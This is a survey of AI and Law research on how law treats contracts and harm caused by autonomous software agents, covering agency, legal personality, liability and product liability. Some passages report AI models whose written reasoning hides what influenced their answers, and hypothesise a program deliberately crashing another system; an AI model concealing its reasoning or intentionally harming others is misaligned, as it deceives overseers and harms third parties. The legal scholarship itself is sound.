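# The legal status, liability and agency of autonomous artificial agents in AI and Law research

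## How software agents became a question for law

A software agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for someone and chooses its own actions without that person reviewing each one. Since the 1990s, lawyers and computer scientists have asked how the law should treat the contracts these programs make and the harm they cause, and whether the programs themselves could have any legal standing. Much of this research appeared in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, an academic journal on computer models of legal reasoning and the legal problems AI raises. The journal's authors also meet at the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL), the field's main conference since 1987, which the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) normally organises every two years, according to IAAIL's *ICAIL 2026*.

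Suppose the owner of a café gives a software agent a budget and the task of keeping the café stocked with coffee beans. The program compares suppliers, picks one the owner has never dealt with, negotiates a price, orders 300 kilos and pays a deposit. The owner learns of the deal only when the beans are delivered, and does not want them.

Suppose a program orders from a supplier on behalf of a café, and the supplier asks the café's owner to pay the rest of the price. The owner replies that no human on the café's side agreed to anything. Both have a point about whose contract it is, since a contract ordinarily rests on an agreement between the parties, and only the program chose the supplier, quantity and price for the café.

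The program can also cause harm outside any contract. If, while comparing prices, it sends so many requests to a small roaster's website that the site goes down for a day, the roaster loses orders. The roaster has no contract that covers the loss, so it has to find someone who is responsible for it. The candidates are the café owner, who was asleep at the time, and the company that built the program, which has never heard of the roaster.

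Because the program made the choice, some lawyers have gone further and asked whether the program itself could owe the money or own the beans. Companies can already do both, although they are not human. But a company can pay debts from its own assets, whereas the café's program has only a budget that belongs to someone else.

### Two kinds of agent, and some legal terms

Part of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "agent", which computer scientists and lawyers use differently. *Defining Software Agents*, a page the research group DBGroup wrote for a 2002 workshop on the law of such programs, describes an agent as a computer system that sits in some environment and can act autonomously in it to meet the objectives of its design. It contrasts this with software such as a payroll program, for which programmers anticipate every step. With an agent, people specify the result they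 want and the program works out the steps. Beyond autonomy, DBGroup found little agreement on what makes something an agent. The ability to learn from experience, for example, is essential in some applications and unwelcome in others. This disagreement matters to lawyers because they have to decide which programs a rule about agents covers.

In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, the principal, so that the act binds the principal. If a café owner authorises a manager to buy beans and the manager orders them, the contract is between the owner and the supplier, and the manager is ordinarily not a party to it. In an article on the beliefs and intentions that people ascribe to programs, the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor (2009) used "agent" for anything capable of autonomous action, and noted that lawyers usually mean someone who acts on behalf of another.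 He needed both senses because the programs he discussed acted autonomously and on behalf of their users.

A chess program that picks its own moves is an agent in the computer scientist's sense but not in the legal sense, because it does not legally bind anyone. So a program that buys beans autonomously does not necessarily have the same legal position as the café's manager. It is safer to use "software agent" for the program, "user" for the person or company it acts for, and "legal agent" for the authorised representative. These terms leave open whether a software agent can be a legal agent.

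A legal person is an entity that can hold rights and duties of its own. Every human being is one, and so is a company. In *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, the lawyers Allen and Widdison (1996) also list ships and, in some cases, international organisations, and find no single principle that dictates when a legal system must recognise a new kind of legal person. Legal personality does not imply intelligence or consciousness, since a ship has neither.

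Attribution is the legal step of treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a given person. When a cashier sells a bottle of milk, the law attributes the sale to the supermarket. A statute can also make an attribution directly, and one did so for computers before most of the literature on software agents was written. Allen and Widdison pointed out that, under the United Kingdom's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988, if a computer generates a work that has no human author, the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation is treated as the author. Parliament could therefore assign authorship without deciding whether the computer had been creative.

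The roaster's claim over its website would be in tort. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim compensation. For example, a careless driver who injures a pedestrian commits a tort. Many torts depend on fault, such as negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else has done. A delivery firm must pay when its driver carelessly injures a pedestrian at work, even if the firm was not careless itself. This rule does not easily extend to a café owner and a software agent, because it requires a wrong by someone like the driver, who is a legal person with duties of care, and the program is not a legal person and has no such duties.

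### From a sale of widgets to a series of workshops

Allen and Widdison cited two American articles from 1992 that had already raised such questions. In one, Leon Wein argued that intelligent machines working unattended should be liable independently of their human masters. In the other, Lawrence Solum discussed whether an artificial intelligence could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. Allen and Widdison added an ordinary commercial setting in which the difficulty would soon arise in practice.

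Up to then, Allen and Widdison explained, companies whose computers traded with each other had mostly already known each other. They signed an "interchange agreement" before the first electronic order, and the machines then repeated orders for goods that the companies had already specified. Lawyers could use the agreement to settle disputes, so hardly anyone needed to ask what legal effect a single exchange between two computers had. Allen and Widdison expected this arrangement to break down once programs began to "roam the Internet" in search of new trading partners, human or machine. The traders using these programs would often have no contact with the other side and know little about the terms.

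Their test case is a sale of widgets. A buyer who has never dealt with the seller asks the seller's computer for a price. The computer checks the stock, calculates a price with a complex formula that it has evolved for itself, and quotes it. The buyer orders, and the computer accepts, dispatches the widgets and debits the buyer's bank account. The seller never learns of the sale. Is there a contract, and if so, between whom?

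Two details of the story make the contract hard to explain. The sale is a one-off, so the parties have no earlier agreement to rely on, and the computer devised the formula itself. If the seller had fixed a price and told the machine to accept any order at that price, a lawyer could say that the stored instructions embodied the seller's intention, much as the mechanism of a vending machine does. That argument is harder to make once the machine revises its own instructions. Somebody must have intended to accept the buyer's order, and the candidates are the machine, which could not be a party to a contract under English or American law, and the seller, who knew nothing about the order. Allen and Widdison weighed making the computer a legal person against several ways of treating it as a machine, and concluded that the law should find a way to uphold such agreements.

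Within a few years, a research community had formed around the question. NLnet (2003) described a Dutch project on the legal side of software agents, which covered whether agents are legal entities, who is liable for damage, and whether a system administrator may "kill" a stranger's agent running on the administrator's own machine. The project concluded only that the area was very broad, that nobody fully understood the legal aspects, and that lawyers and computer scientists would need each other to make progress. A European project called Alfebiite, on ethical behaviour among the inhabitants of an electronic economy, also had a legal strand, and Bing and Sartor (2003) published its results in *The law of electronic agents*.

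The LEA workshops took their initials from the same phrase, "the law of electronic agents". The first took place in Bologna on 13 July 2002, just before AAMAS, a large computer science conference on autonomous agents, according to that conference's programme. The second, whose proceedings are *LEA 2003* (2003), took place in Edinburgh on 24 June 2003 in connection with ICAIL, and brought the subject into the AI and Law community.

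A double issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law* followed in 2004 (volume 12, issues 1 and 2). The bibliographic site researchr lists a foreword by Anja Oskamp and Emily Weitzenböck and six papers, whose range suggests how broad the subject then was. Frances Brazier, Oskamp and three colleagues wrote two of the papers. In one, they considered programs that travel between computers and run on machines whose owners have no relation to the program's user. They examined whether the administrator of such a machine may slow the program down or remove it, and what protection the user has. In the other, *Anonymity and software agents* (2004), they noted that a software agent often carries its user's credit card and bank details, and examined whether the law allows user and agent to remain anonymous.

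Jon Bing wrote on intellectual property. Weitzenböck compared the duties of good faith that different legal systems impose on people who negotiate and perform contracts. Designers of negotiating programs would have to build in these duties. Jonathan Gelati, Antonino Rotolo, Sartor and Guido Governatori used formal logic to analyze how one party comes to act in another's name, as an "agent" does in the legal sense. Steffen Wettig and Eberhard Zehendner went furthest from existing law by proposing an "electronic person" whose liability would be limited.

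None of the six titles mentions harm to outsiders such as the roaster, but the organisers of the next ICAIL workshop put it on their agenda. The series also met in 2004, when its contributions included *Signatures by electronic agents* (2004), and returned to Bologna in June 2005 alongside that year's ICAIL. The 2005 call for papers, which LEFIS's *Deadline Extension to LEA05* (2005) reproduces, lists nineteen topics. They include the legal capacity and personality of agents, contracts made through or by them, liability in tort for the damage they cause, and the legal relevance of their "mental states", such as intention and negligence.

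This last topic is the least obvious of the nineteen and in some ways the most important, because many rules of contract and tort depend on what somebody knew or intended. Oskamp and Cevenini edited the proceedings, *LEA 2005*, which became the fifth volume in the workshop series of ICAIL's parent association. By then the main conference also covered the subject, and its proceedings included *Conclusion of contracts by electronic agents* (2005).

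### From machine law to agentic AI

The journal returned to the subject in September 2017 with a special issue on what its editors, Bartosz Brożek, Jaap Hage and Bipin Indurkhya, called "machine law". The contributors of 2004 had written mostly about programs that trade or travel on the internet, but the 2017 papers, as listed in the computer science bibliography dblp, are about autonomous machines in general, including robots. Hage wrote on the responsibility of autonomous agents, Brożek and Marek Jakubiec on the legal responsibility of autonomous machines, and Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant on "synthetic persons". Lily Frank and Sven Nyholm discussed whether a robot could consent to sex. Personality and responsibility, which had been two entries on a long list in 2005, were now the issue's central topics.

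The older puzzle about the word "agent" persisted. *Law and software agents: Are they "Agents" by the way?* (2021), another article in the journal, does not promise a final answer. It offers "temporary relief" until software agents become reliable and autonomous enough for the law to regard them, and not their users, as the source of the relevant action.

Developers then began to equip programs built on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, to carry out tasks. These systems were one reason the organisers gave for holding a full-day Legal Agents Workshop at ICAIL in Singapore on 12 June 2026, twenty-four years after the first LEA workshop. The workshop's *Call for Papers* describes research on agents in AI and Law as fragmented, and states that questions about what an agent is and what it should do had become more pressing and more contested.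 The organisers hoped to provide "a starting point for future research".

The organisers of the Legal Agents Workshop posted its *Programme* in advance, marked as subject to change. It lists twelve papers in four sessions. Judging by the titles, most concern programs that do legal work: two on drafting patents or patent claims, one on simulated juries, and one on expert-level reasoning in Polish criminal law. Only a few are about the law that applies to agents. Georg Borges was to speak on agentic AI and the European Union's AI Act, and Yunping Liu on large satellite constellations, whose autonomous coordination strains the law of outer space. Lucia Franke's title, "Who Speaks When the Agent Speaks?", comes closest to the widget seller's problem. Her subject was speech act theory, the philosophical account of how people perform acts such as promising or accepting by saying something. Contract,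 tort and personality, all prominent in the 2005 call, do not appear in any of the twelve titles, though titles are limited evidence of what a paper argues.

Allen and Widdison wrote about roaming trading programs as a future development, and businesses have since begun to use AI agents to trade. In April 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) reported in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* that organisations were investing heavily to widen what AI agents can "buy, negotiate, approve, and execute". It said companies were already deploying such systems at growing scale and speed, often with far less direct human involvement than in earlier online trade. The report gives no count of the transactions, and the association has some interest in predicting disputes because it earns money from resolving them.

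Still, the difficulties on its list are the same as the café owner's: an error in a transaction, an allegation of harm, and a deal in which nobody can explain what the agent agreed to or on whose authority. Bridget McCormack, who heads the association, and the law professor David Hoffman expect courts to resolve these disputes with existing doctrines that were not designed for autonomous agents, and they predict costly and inconsistent results.

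## Cognitive states of software agents and liability for harm

Fraud requires a victim who believes something false, and courts take damage more seriously if it was intentional. When a program places an order or causes damage, lawyers have to decide whether words like "believe" and "intend" still apply. Sartor (2009), in *Cognitive Automata and the Law*, considered two ways of avoiding the question. Legislators could remove mental terms from the law, but the result would offend most people's sense of justice. Or they could keep those terms for humans and write separate rules for machines, based only on outward behaviour, but then similar cases would end differently. He preferred to understand beliefs, goals and intentions, which he called cognitive states, in a sense neutral enough to cover some programs.

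### From a chess program to a user's duties

Sartor's argument starts from three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which he borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature, as when calculating the speed of a stone dropping from the tower of Pisa. From the design stance, one assumes that an artefact will do what its maker built it to do. For example, someone who presses the button on a lighter expects a spark without knowing any physics. From the intentional stance, one ascribes goals and beliefs to the thing and assumes that it will pursue those goals rationally in light of those beliefs.

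Sartor argues that people dealing with software agents that trade are in the same position as a chess champion facing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov. The champion cannot know the electrical state of every component, and knowing that engineers designed the program to play well does not help to predict its next move. Even a programmer who helped to build it could not work through its instructions mentally. It helps more to reason as one would against a human opponent: it wants my rook, the rook is undefended, so it will take the rook. Similarly, the user of a software agent seldom knows how it works inside, and the other side knows even less because it cannot read the code. A supplier who receives an order for beans from a café's program can only assume that the program wants them.

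Courts already protect people who rely on such assumptions about each other. If a seller's words reasonably convey an intention to sell, the buyer can usually enforce the sale, whatever the seller privately intended. Sartor sees this rule as supporting the intentional stance, because people can safely act on what others appear to intend. The stance also applies to organisations. In a large online shop, managers set the strategy without knowing the prices, employees enter the prices, and software makes the contracts. No one person knows all of this, yet customers deal with the shop as a single seller that knows its own terms. Sartor concludes that the law should not refuse to recognise the intentions of programs that people can understand only through the intentional stance.

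The café's owner intended the program to find things out and decide, which Sartor calls cognitive delegation, but never formed any intention about 300 kilos of beans from an unfamiliar supplier. A shopkeeper who works out a price on a calculator and then makes an offer adopts the result, so a court need only consider what the shopkeeper believed. When a software agent acts without review, nobody adopts the result, and the only beliefs and intentions about that act are the program's. They can therefore help determine what the user owes and what others owe the user, although the program has no rights or duties of its own.

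### Objections and two readings of "belief"

One objection is that the law can deal only with behaviour because judges cannot see into minds. Sartor answers that judges infer mental states from behaviour all the time. Buying a gun, for example, may suggest an intention to kill. Another objection is that his view puts machines on the same level as humans. But in his account, a program's states affect only the rights and duties of people and companies, and whether a machine deserves protection for its own sake is a separate question. A third objection is that lawyers would have to choose a theory of mind when philosophers and psychologists cannot agree on one. Sartor replies that he relies on common-sense observations about agency and needs no deep theory.

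The philosopher John Searle held that a state is mental only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. Sartor rejects this condition because it would rule out the intentional stance for everything non-human, unless one made "consciousness" a trivial notion. He distinguishes behaving in ways that beliefs and goals can explain from the richer ability to see oneself as having beliefs and goals. He finds the richer ability in humans and their organisations but not in software agents. Sartor is mainly proposing how lawyers should use words like "belief", not refuting Searle, who could agree that it is useful to talk of a program's beliefs and still deny that it has any.

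A statement about a program's beliefs or goals can be read in two ways. On one reading, it is an interpretation of the program's behaviour. Two draughts programs that make the same move in every position then have the same goals, even if one calculates its moves and the other looks them up in a table. On the other reading, a belief is an internal state that varies with some fact in the world and helps the program respond to it. A web shop that stores a buyer's name "believes" that this is who is ordering, and a buyer who types a false name deceives it. Similarly, a program has the goal of buying some goods if an entry in its task list keeps it searching until it has bought them, and the entry is then deleted.

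Sartor thinks lawyers need not choose between these readings, since a program that behaves as if it had a belief usually does so because it has an internal state of that kind. But neither reading explains why anyone should pay for damage. Describing a chess program as wanting a rook may be useful yet have no legal consequences. Sartor therefore needs a case in which ignoring the program's states leads to a bad result.

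### "Price offered Euro 75"

Suppose a software agent sends another computer system the message "price offered Euro 75". The receiving system has a fault, and the message makes it crash. The system's owner wants compensation from the software agent's user.

Under the idea of "adequate" causality, an act causes only its normal effects. A crash is not a normal effect of a price offer, so the user would owe nothing. Sartor then imagines two versions of the story in which the program sends the same message. In one, the program wanted to buy something and made an honest offer. In the other, it knew of the fault and sent the message to crash the system.

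If courts look only at behaviour, they must treat both versions the same way, and neither user is liable. Sartor objects that this would reward people for building programs that exploit weaknesses in other systems, since each attack would be a normally innocent act. He therefore holds the user liable when the program meant to cause the crash but not when it made an honest offer. The same distinction applies to humans. Someone who knows of exceptional circumstances and exploits them cannot excuse the result by calling it unusual.

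The example also shows why the two readings of a cognitive state matter in practice. An investigator who can inspect the program's internals may find a record of the fault and a plan to exploit it, but one who can only observe its behaviour sees a single message that either an honest buyer or a saboteur could have sent. The two would have behaved differently only in other circumstances. If someone had repaired the fault, the honest buyer would still have made its offer, while the saboteur would have had no reason to.

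More generally, Sartor would hold users liable for harm that their programs intended, foresaw, or should have foreseen and avoided. He treats a program that fails to anticipate the likely effects of its actions as a faulty device, not as an agent to blame for carelessness, and its user is liable as the user of a faulty machine. If the program took all the care that the activity demands, the user owes nothing, unless the law imposes liability without fault. On this view, the café owner, though asleep at the time, would have to compensate the roaster if a careful buyer would have realised that so many requests could bring down a small website.

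Liability for harm caused by things often depends on whether the owner failed to control them. Sartor finds this a poor fit for software agents, because they act in ways that their users cannot foresee, and victims who had to prove a lack of control would often get no compensation. An employer's vicarious liability depends instead on the employee's wrong, whether or not the employer could have foreseen it, so a court examines what the employee did and knew. Sartor wants courts to examine the program in the same way.

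Sartor argues that a user could easily have constrained a program to prevent malicious acts, but he also points out that users often have no access to the source code and may not be allowed to modify it. This weakens the case for making the user pay, because the developer may be better placed to stop a program from looking for faults. Sartor allows for this elsewhere in the article, where he suggests placing liability on whoever can prevent or insure against the damage most cheaply.

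Others have since taken up the comparison with employment. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) proposes making those who deploy autonomous machines vicariously liable, and treating the machines as legal agents but not as legal persons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) discusses AI agents as actors that bear legal duties themselves. Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by someone other than the person held liable, which courts could find more easily if a program could have duties.

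### What a program knows, and whether its user knows it too

In the malicious version of the story, the program "knew" of the fault. Chopra and White devote a chapter of *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) to what such a statement means. They start from the idea that people count as knowing things that they can easily look up and use. In *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, Chopra (2012) gives the example of a passer-by who asks whether you know the time. You say yes while still reaching for your phone.

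From this they derive four conditions. An artificial agent knows a proposition if and only if:

1. the proposition is true;
2. the agent has ready access to the information;
3. the agent can use the information to fulfil its function;
4. the agent gained access to the information through a reliable process.

Amazon's website, for example, knows a customer's address if four conditions hold: the address is correct, the site can retrieve it without computing for impractically long, the site can use it to send books, and the address reached the database through code that works properly rather than by a fluke. Belief, as Sartor defines it, does not require the first condition, correctness. A web shop that accepts a false name believes the name is correct but does not know it, and a lawyer needs the concept of belief to describe the deception.

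Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, had already asked when a principal knows what its artificial agent knows. If such programs can be legal agents, as they believe, an existing rule can apply. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a principal generally has notice of a fact that an agent knows if the fact is material to the agent's duties, unless the agent is acting against the principal's interests. So if the café's purchasing program is a legal agent and a supplier warns it that a batch of beans is contaminated, the café has notice of the contamination even if no human there has read the warning.

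In *Artificial Agents and the Law*, Chopra (2012) considers privacy an even stronger reason than contracts for treating programs as legal agents. He wants to defeat what he calls the Google defence, the claim that nobody's privacy suffers as long as no human reads the email. In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, Chopra and White argue that what the program can do matters, and that it is irrelevant that only a program had access to the data.

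The condition of ready access is harder to apply to current systems. A program that can search the web has fairly quick access to a vast number of facts, so a café owner who uses one could "know" far more than any human manager would. Chopra acknowledges that what the owner knows depends on how strictly one defines ready access. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes a mathematical measure of what a company knows and applies it to legal standards, including actual knowledge, constructive knowledge (what someone ought to have known) and wilful blindness. So far, the only illustration of the measure is a simulation of a toy model.

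### An airline's chatbot

Chopra and White distinguish between schemes of liability for harm that treat an artificial agent as an instrument and those that treat it as an actor or legal agent. They also discuss the liability of suppliers and of the artificial agent itself. The choice of scheme affects what a victim has to prove. If the artificial agent is treated as an instrument, the victim typically has to show that the user was careless with it. If it is treated like an employee, the victim has to show that it did something that would be a tort if a human employee did it. A claim against the supplier usually depends on a defect or careless design.

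A tribunal faced this choice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline did not grant the reduction after travel, as another page on its site explained. When Moffatt claimed the difference, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

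The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

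The tribunal protected Moffatt's reliance on what the chatbot told him, as Sartor would have wished. It did not consider what the chatbot believed, because the airline's own carelessness was enough for liability. The decision does not bind other courts, and a false statement about fares is an easy case. If a well-tested program crashed someone's system on purpose, it would be harder to show that the program's user had been careless.

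### Finding out what a program intended

Sartor assumes "for the sake of the example" that there are enough clues to establish what the two programs intended. Current software agents often leave more clues than a human would. Many run on language models that write out their reasoning before they act, and their logs can record each web page they opened and each command they ran. If a log recorded a program looking up a fault, writing that it would exploit the fault and then sending the message, that would be strong evidence of intent.

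A log without such a plan is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer ones, but the experiment gives courts a reason not to conclude that a program had no intent to harm just because its written reasoning shows none.

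The experiment suggests another way to investigate the "Euro 75" message. The researchers learned what influenced the models by changing the question, without relying on the models' explanations. An investigator could similarly run the software agent many times with the fault and many times with it repaired, and compare how often it sends the message. This test is impossible with a human suspect, but it requires the same version of the model and a record of the program's input, and the developer or user may have kept neither.

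### Intent as a legal tool

Some recent authors want to make liability depend less on what happens inside the program. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that courts use legal intent to decide which promises are binding, whom to blame and who should bear a risk, and that it has never been a plain report of someone's inner state. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Companies can also commit crimes that require intent, although they have no minds.

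Gervais and Nay conclude that courts should ask when to treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and should then attribute that conduct to identifiable humans or companies. They propose factors for deciding when to treat conduct as intentional. They also report evidence from two experiments that AI agents keep pursuing a goal through a series of failures and develop negotiating strategies that nobody programmed.

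This is close to Sartor's position, since both views make a program's conduct legally relevant without making the program a person. On Sartor's view, however, a court needs to know whether the program really meant to crash the system, at least where its behaviour leaves this unclear. Gervais and Nay can let a court decide on policy grounds how to classify the act, which avoids some problems of proof but not all of them. If a court treats every harmful message as intentional, the user who sent an honest offer also has to pay. To spare that user, the court still needs evidence that distinguishes the two programs.

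*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) instead uses such evidence to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In its example, a user asks a program for a report on market trends, and the program launches other programs that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and may have known nothing of the copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose to examine how the system pursues goals, how it predicts outcomes and what safeguards it has, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care respectively. A court would then trace these features back to the choices each party made. This would help when the user cannot modify the software, because a developer who left out a safeguard could bear part of the loss.

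### Product liability in the European Union

A victim may not need to address the program's intentions if the program counts as a defective product. Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that American tort law needs only targeted refinements to deal with AI agents, such as classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly classifies software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

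Under the EU's product liability directive, manufacturers are liable without fault if a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, which could include logs, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The think tank interface thinks the directive will probably apply to AI agents.

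But the directive would not help the roaster. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, and it does not cover lost business on its own or property that people use only for their profession. It is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a user such as the café owner would not normally be liable under it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The roaster's claim against the café, and a claim over a crash like the one in the "Euro 75" example, would therefore still depend largely on the tort law of each member state.

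## Contracts made by software agents

A contract ordinarily needs two parties, agreement on its terms and an intention to be legally bound. Agreement and intention are hard to find in the café's order for beans, since the program cannot be a party and the owner did not know about the deal. Requiring owners to check each order would defeat the purpose of such programs. *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999) points out that they exist to let traders make deals that they have not reviewed and may not know about.

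### Five ways to find an agreement

Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents* (2004), compared five solutions. The most common treats the program as a mere tool of its user, like a telephone. Everything the program sends counts as the user's own message, even if the user neither intended nor predicted it. This is stricter than the rule for human agents, since an employer can often disown a deal that an employee had no authority to make. Chopra and White thought this approach would become less realistic as programs became more autonomous, and that making users pay whenever a program behaves erratically could be unjust and inefficient.

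Another solution is to treat the user like the organiser of a competition, who makes an offer to the whole world that people accept by doing what the rules require. By putting a program online, the user could be making a standing offer to honour the contracts the program makes. Critics object that if the program sets the terms itself, the user cannot have intended them. Chopra and White answer that the law could treat the offer as excluding terms that nobody could reasonably expect the user to accept.

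A court could also apply the objective theory of intention, which bound the joking seller in *Lucy v. Zehmer*. Under this theory, there is a contract if the supplier had good reason to believe that the café wanted the beans.

Some lawyers doubt that this theory can cover deals the user could not predict. Chopra and White reply that acting autonomously is different from acting unpredictably. A good employee makes many decisions the employer never hears about, but stays within known limits. By this standard, an order for 300 kilos at a normal price is merely autonomous. If the program ordered 300 tonnes, a supplier who knew the customer was a small café could not reasonably think the owner wanted that much.

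The two remaining solutions give the program a legal role of its own. It could be a legal agent, whose authorised acts bind the user, without being a legal person. Or it could be a legal person, which others could sue. The choice matters most when a program acts erratically:

| Solution | Who bears the loss at first | Who else might have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | The user | The program's designer, if the user has a claim under a contract or product liability law |
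| Standing offer | The other party, if it could not reasonably believe that the user would agree | Chopra and White name nobody |
| Objective theory | The other party, on the same condition | Chopra and White name nobody |
| Legal agent without personality | The other party, if the program went beyond its actual and apparent authority | The designer, under product liability law |
| Legal person | The other party, on the same condition | The program itself, which might then sue its designer |

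Chopra and White left open who should bear this risk, which they regarded as a difficult question for the economics of law. They expected courts to keep treating programs as tools for some time, but thought that agency law might replace this approach as programs became more sophisticated. They also thought that the problem of contracts alone did not justify making programs legal persons.

### The program as a legal agent

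When a human agent makes a contract for a principal, courts normally decide whether it binds the principal by asking what authority the agent had. Chopra and White propose applying the same test to programs. A program's actual authority would cover the contracts it has both the permission and the means to make. Its apparent authority would cover those the user lets other people believe it may make. Suppose the café's program has bought 100 kilos a month from the same roaster for a year. The owner lowers its limit to 50 kilos without telling the roaster, and a fault makes the program order 100 again. The order exceeds the program's actual authority, but the roaster could argue that it was within the program's apparent authority.

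Chopra and White argue that an agent can bind someone else without being a legal person. Roman slaves, for example, were not legal persons but could make contracts on behalf of their masters. Chopra and White use this example in reply to the objection that something that is not a person cannot consent to anything.

Another objection is that programs lack the intellect to exchange promises. Chopra and White respond by comparing a shopping website with the telephone clerk it replaces. The website sends the buyer the right details and updates the seller's records, usually more reliably than the clerk did. Chopra and White think a court applying the objective theory needs no more than this, and that judges will have to take the intentional stance towards programs to make sense of what programs do.

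Some legal systems also require a contract between agent and principal, which a program could not make. Anglo-American law needs no such contract if the principal is willing to let the agent act. It also lets children acting as agents make contracts for adults that the children could not make for themselves. However, it requires an agent to be of sound mind and to understand the nature of the act. Chopra and White concede that this requirement would have to change before the law could treat programs without human-like intelligence as true legal agents.

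Kerr had also preferred agency law to making programs legal persons. In the second chapter of their 2011 book, Chopra and White examine closed and open systems separately. Traders in a closed system can agree on rules in advance, as companies did with interchange agreements, but strangers who meet in an open system have to rely on general law. They also evaluate agency law as a solution and discuss two American cases about programs that gathered information from other companies' websites.

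In a 2004 paper, Gelati, Rotolo, Sartor and Governatori tried to state such relationships precisely enough for a computer to use. They started from normative positions, which are duties, permissions and powers. Someone has declarative power if they can create such positions for others by proclaiming them. Representation is the capacity to act in a principal's name, and mandate is the duty to do what the principal has asked. They applied these definitions to the contract-net protocol, in which one program announces a task, others bid for it and the first awards the work.

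Logics of this kind often use an operator E for action. In *A computational framework for institutional agency*, for example, *E_i A* means that agent *i* brings it about that *A*. If *p* is the café's program, *u* its owner and *A* the acceptance of a supplier's offer, one could express representation as a rule that *E_p A* counts as *E_u A*. The rule does not mention any duty of the program, so the program can bind the owner without a mandate. Conversely, a manager can have a duty to find a supplier without the power to sign the contract. This separation helps Chopra and White, who need the program to have a legal agent's power but not its duties.

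### Doubts about the word "agent"

In *Law and software agents*, Emad Dahiyat doubts that agency law fits software agents. An American definition he quotes requires both sides to consent and the agent to act subject to the principal's control. But advanced programs modify their own instructions and work on distant machines while the user is offline. Dahiyat rejects one defender's argument that computers make good agents because they do precisely what they are told, replying that if this were true there would be no problem to solve.

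He also points out that human agents owe their principals loyalty and obedience, and can be liable if they exceed their authority. A program owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so in practice the user will have to pay and cannot recover the money from the program. He does not accept the comparison with Roman slaves either, because slaves understood what they were doing. He adds that treating programs like slaves would be unfair to outsiders, because a master could disown any contract he had not explicitly authorised in advance.

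Chopra and White had already answered the objection about suing the agent. People rarely sue human agents, so those who deal with a program lose little by being unable to sue it. They also allow for apparent authority, which protects outsiders better than Dahiyat's version of Roman law would. The objection about loyalty is stronger, because loyalty is harder to replace. If a program favours suppliers that pay its developer, the café's owner may get worse beans at a higher price, even though every order is within the program's authority. Rules about authority determine whether the supplier can enforce the orders, but they do not give the owner a remedy for this bias.

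Dahiyat would treat a simple program that compares prices and leaves the decision to a human as a communication tool, whose messages bind the user unless the other side had reason to know that something was wrong. For programs that decide autonomously, he suggests that companies set up for online trading should use them in the company's name and register their digital signatures. But the same program may now ask for approval of one order and place the next by itself, so a court would have to classify each action, not just the program.

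### A gold ring for 20 euros

Sartor imagines a program that sells old jewellery online and sets prices by weight, age and material, using a database that an expert has prepared. The expert has mistakenly listed a solid gold ring as gold-plated silver, so the program offers it for 20 euros, and a buyer accepts. Anyone who looks at the photograph online can read "solid gold 18 K" on the ring.

If the program is only a tool, the seller has offered the ring for 20 euros and must hand it over. The program's designer is unlikely to have to pay for the loss, because the software worked properly and the error was in the data. If the buyer read the words in the photograph, the standing offer and the objective theory both protect the seller, because the buyer could hardly believe that the seller wanted to sell a gold ring so cheaply.

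Treating the program as a legal agent or a legal person does not settle the matter. In both cases it acted within its authority, because it sold the pieces at prices based on the database, as the seller had authorised. The seller therefore needs a rule about mistakes under either solution.

Legal systems generally let people cancel a contract they made because of an important mistake, if the other party could have recognised it. Sartor would apply this rule to the program's mistake. The program believed that the ring was silver, this belief determined the price, and the buyer could see that it was false. The contract should therefore be voidable, meaning the seller can cancel it. If the photograph had not shown the words and nothing else had revealed the mistake, the sale would stand.

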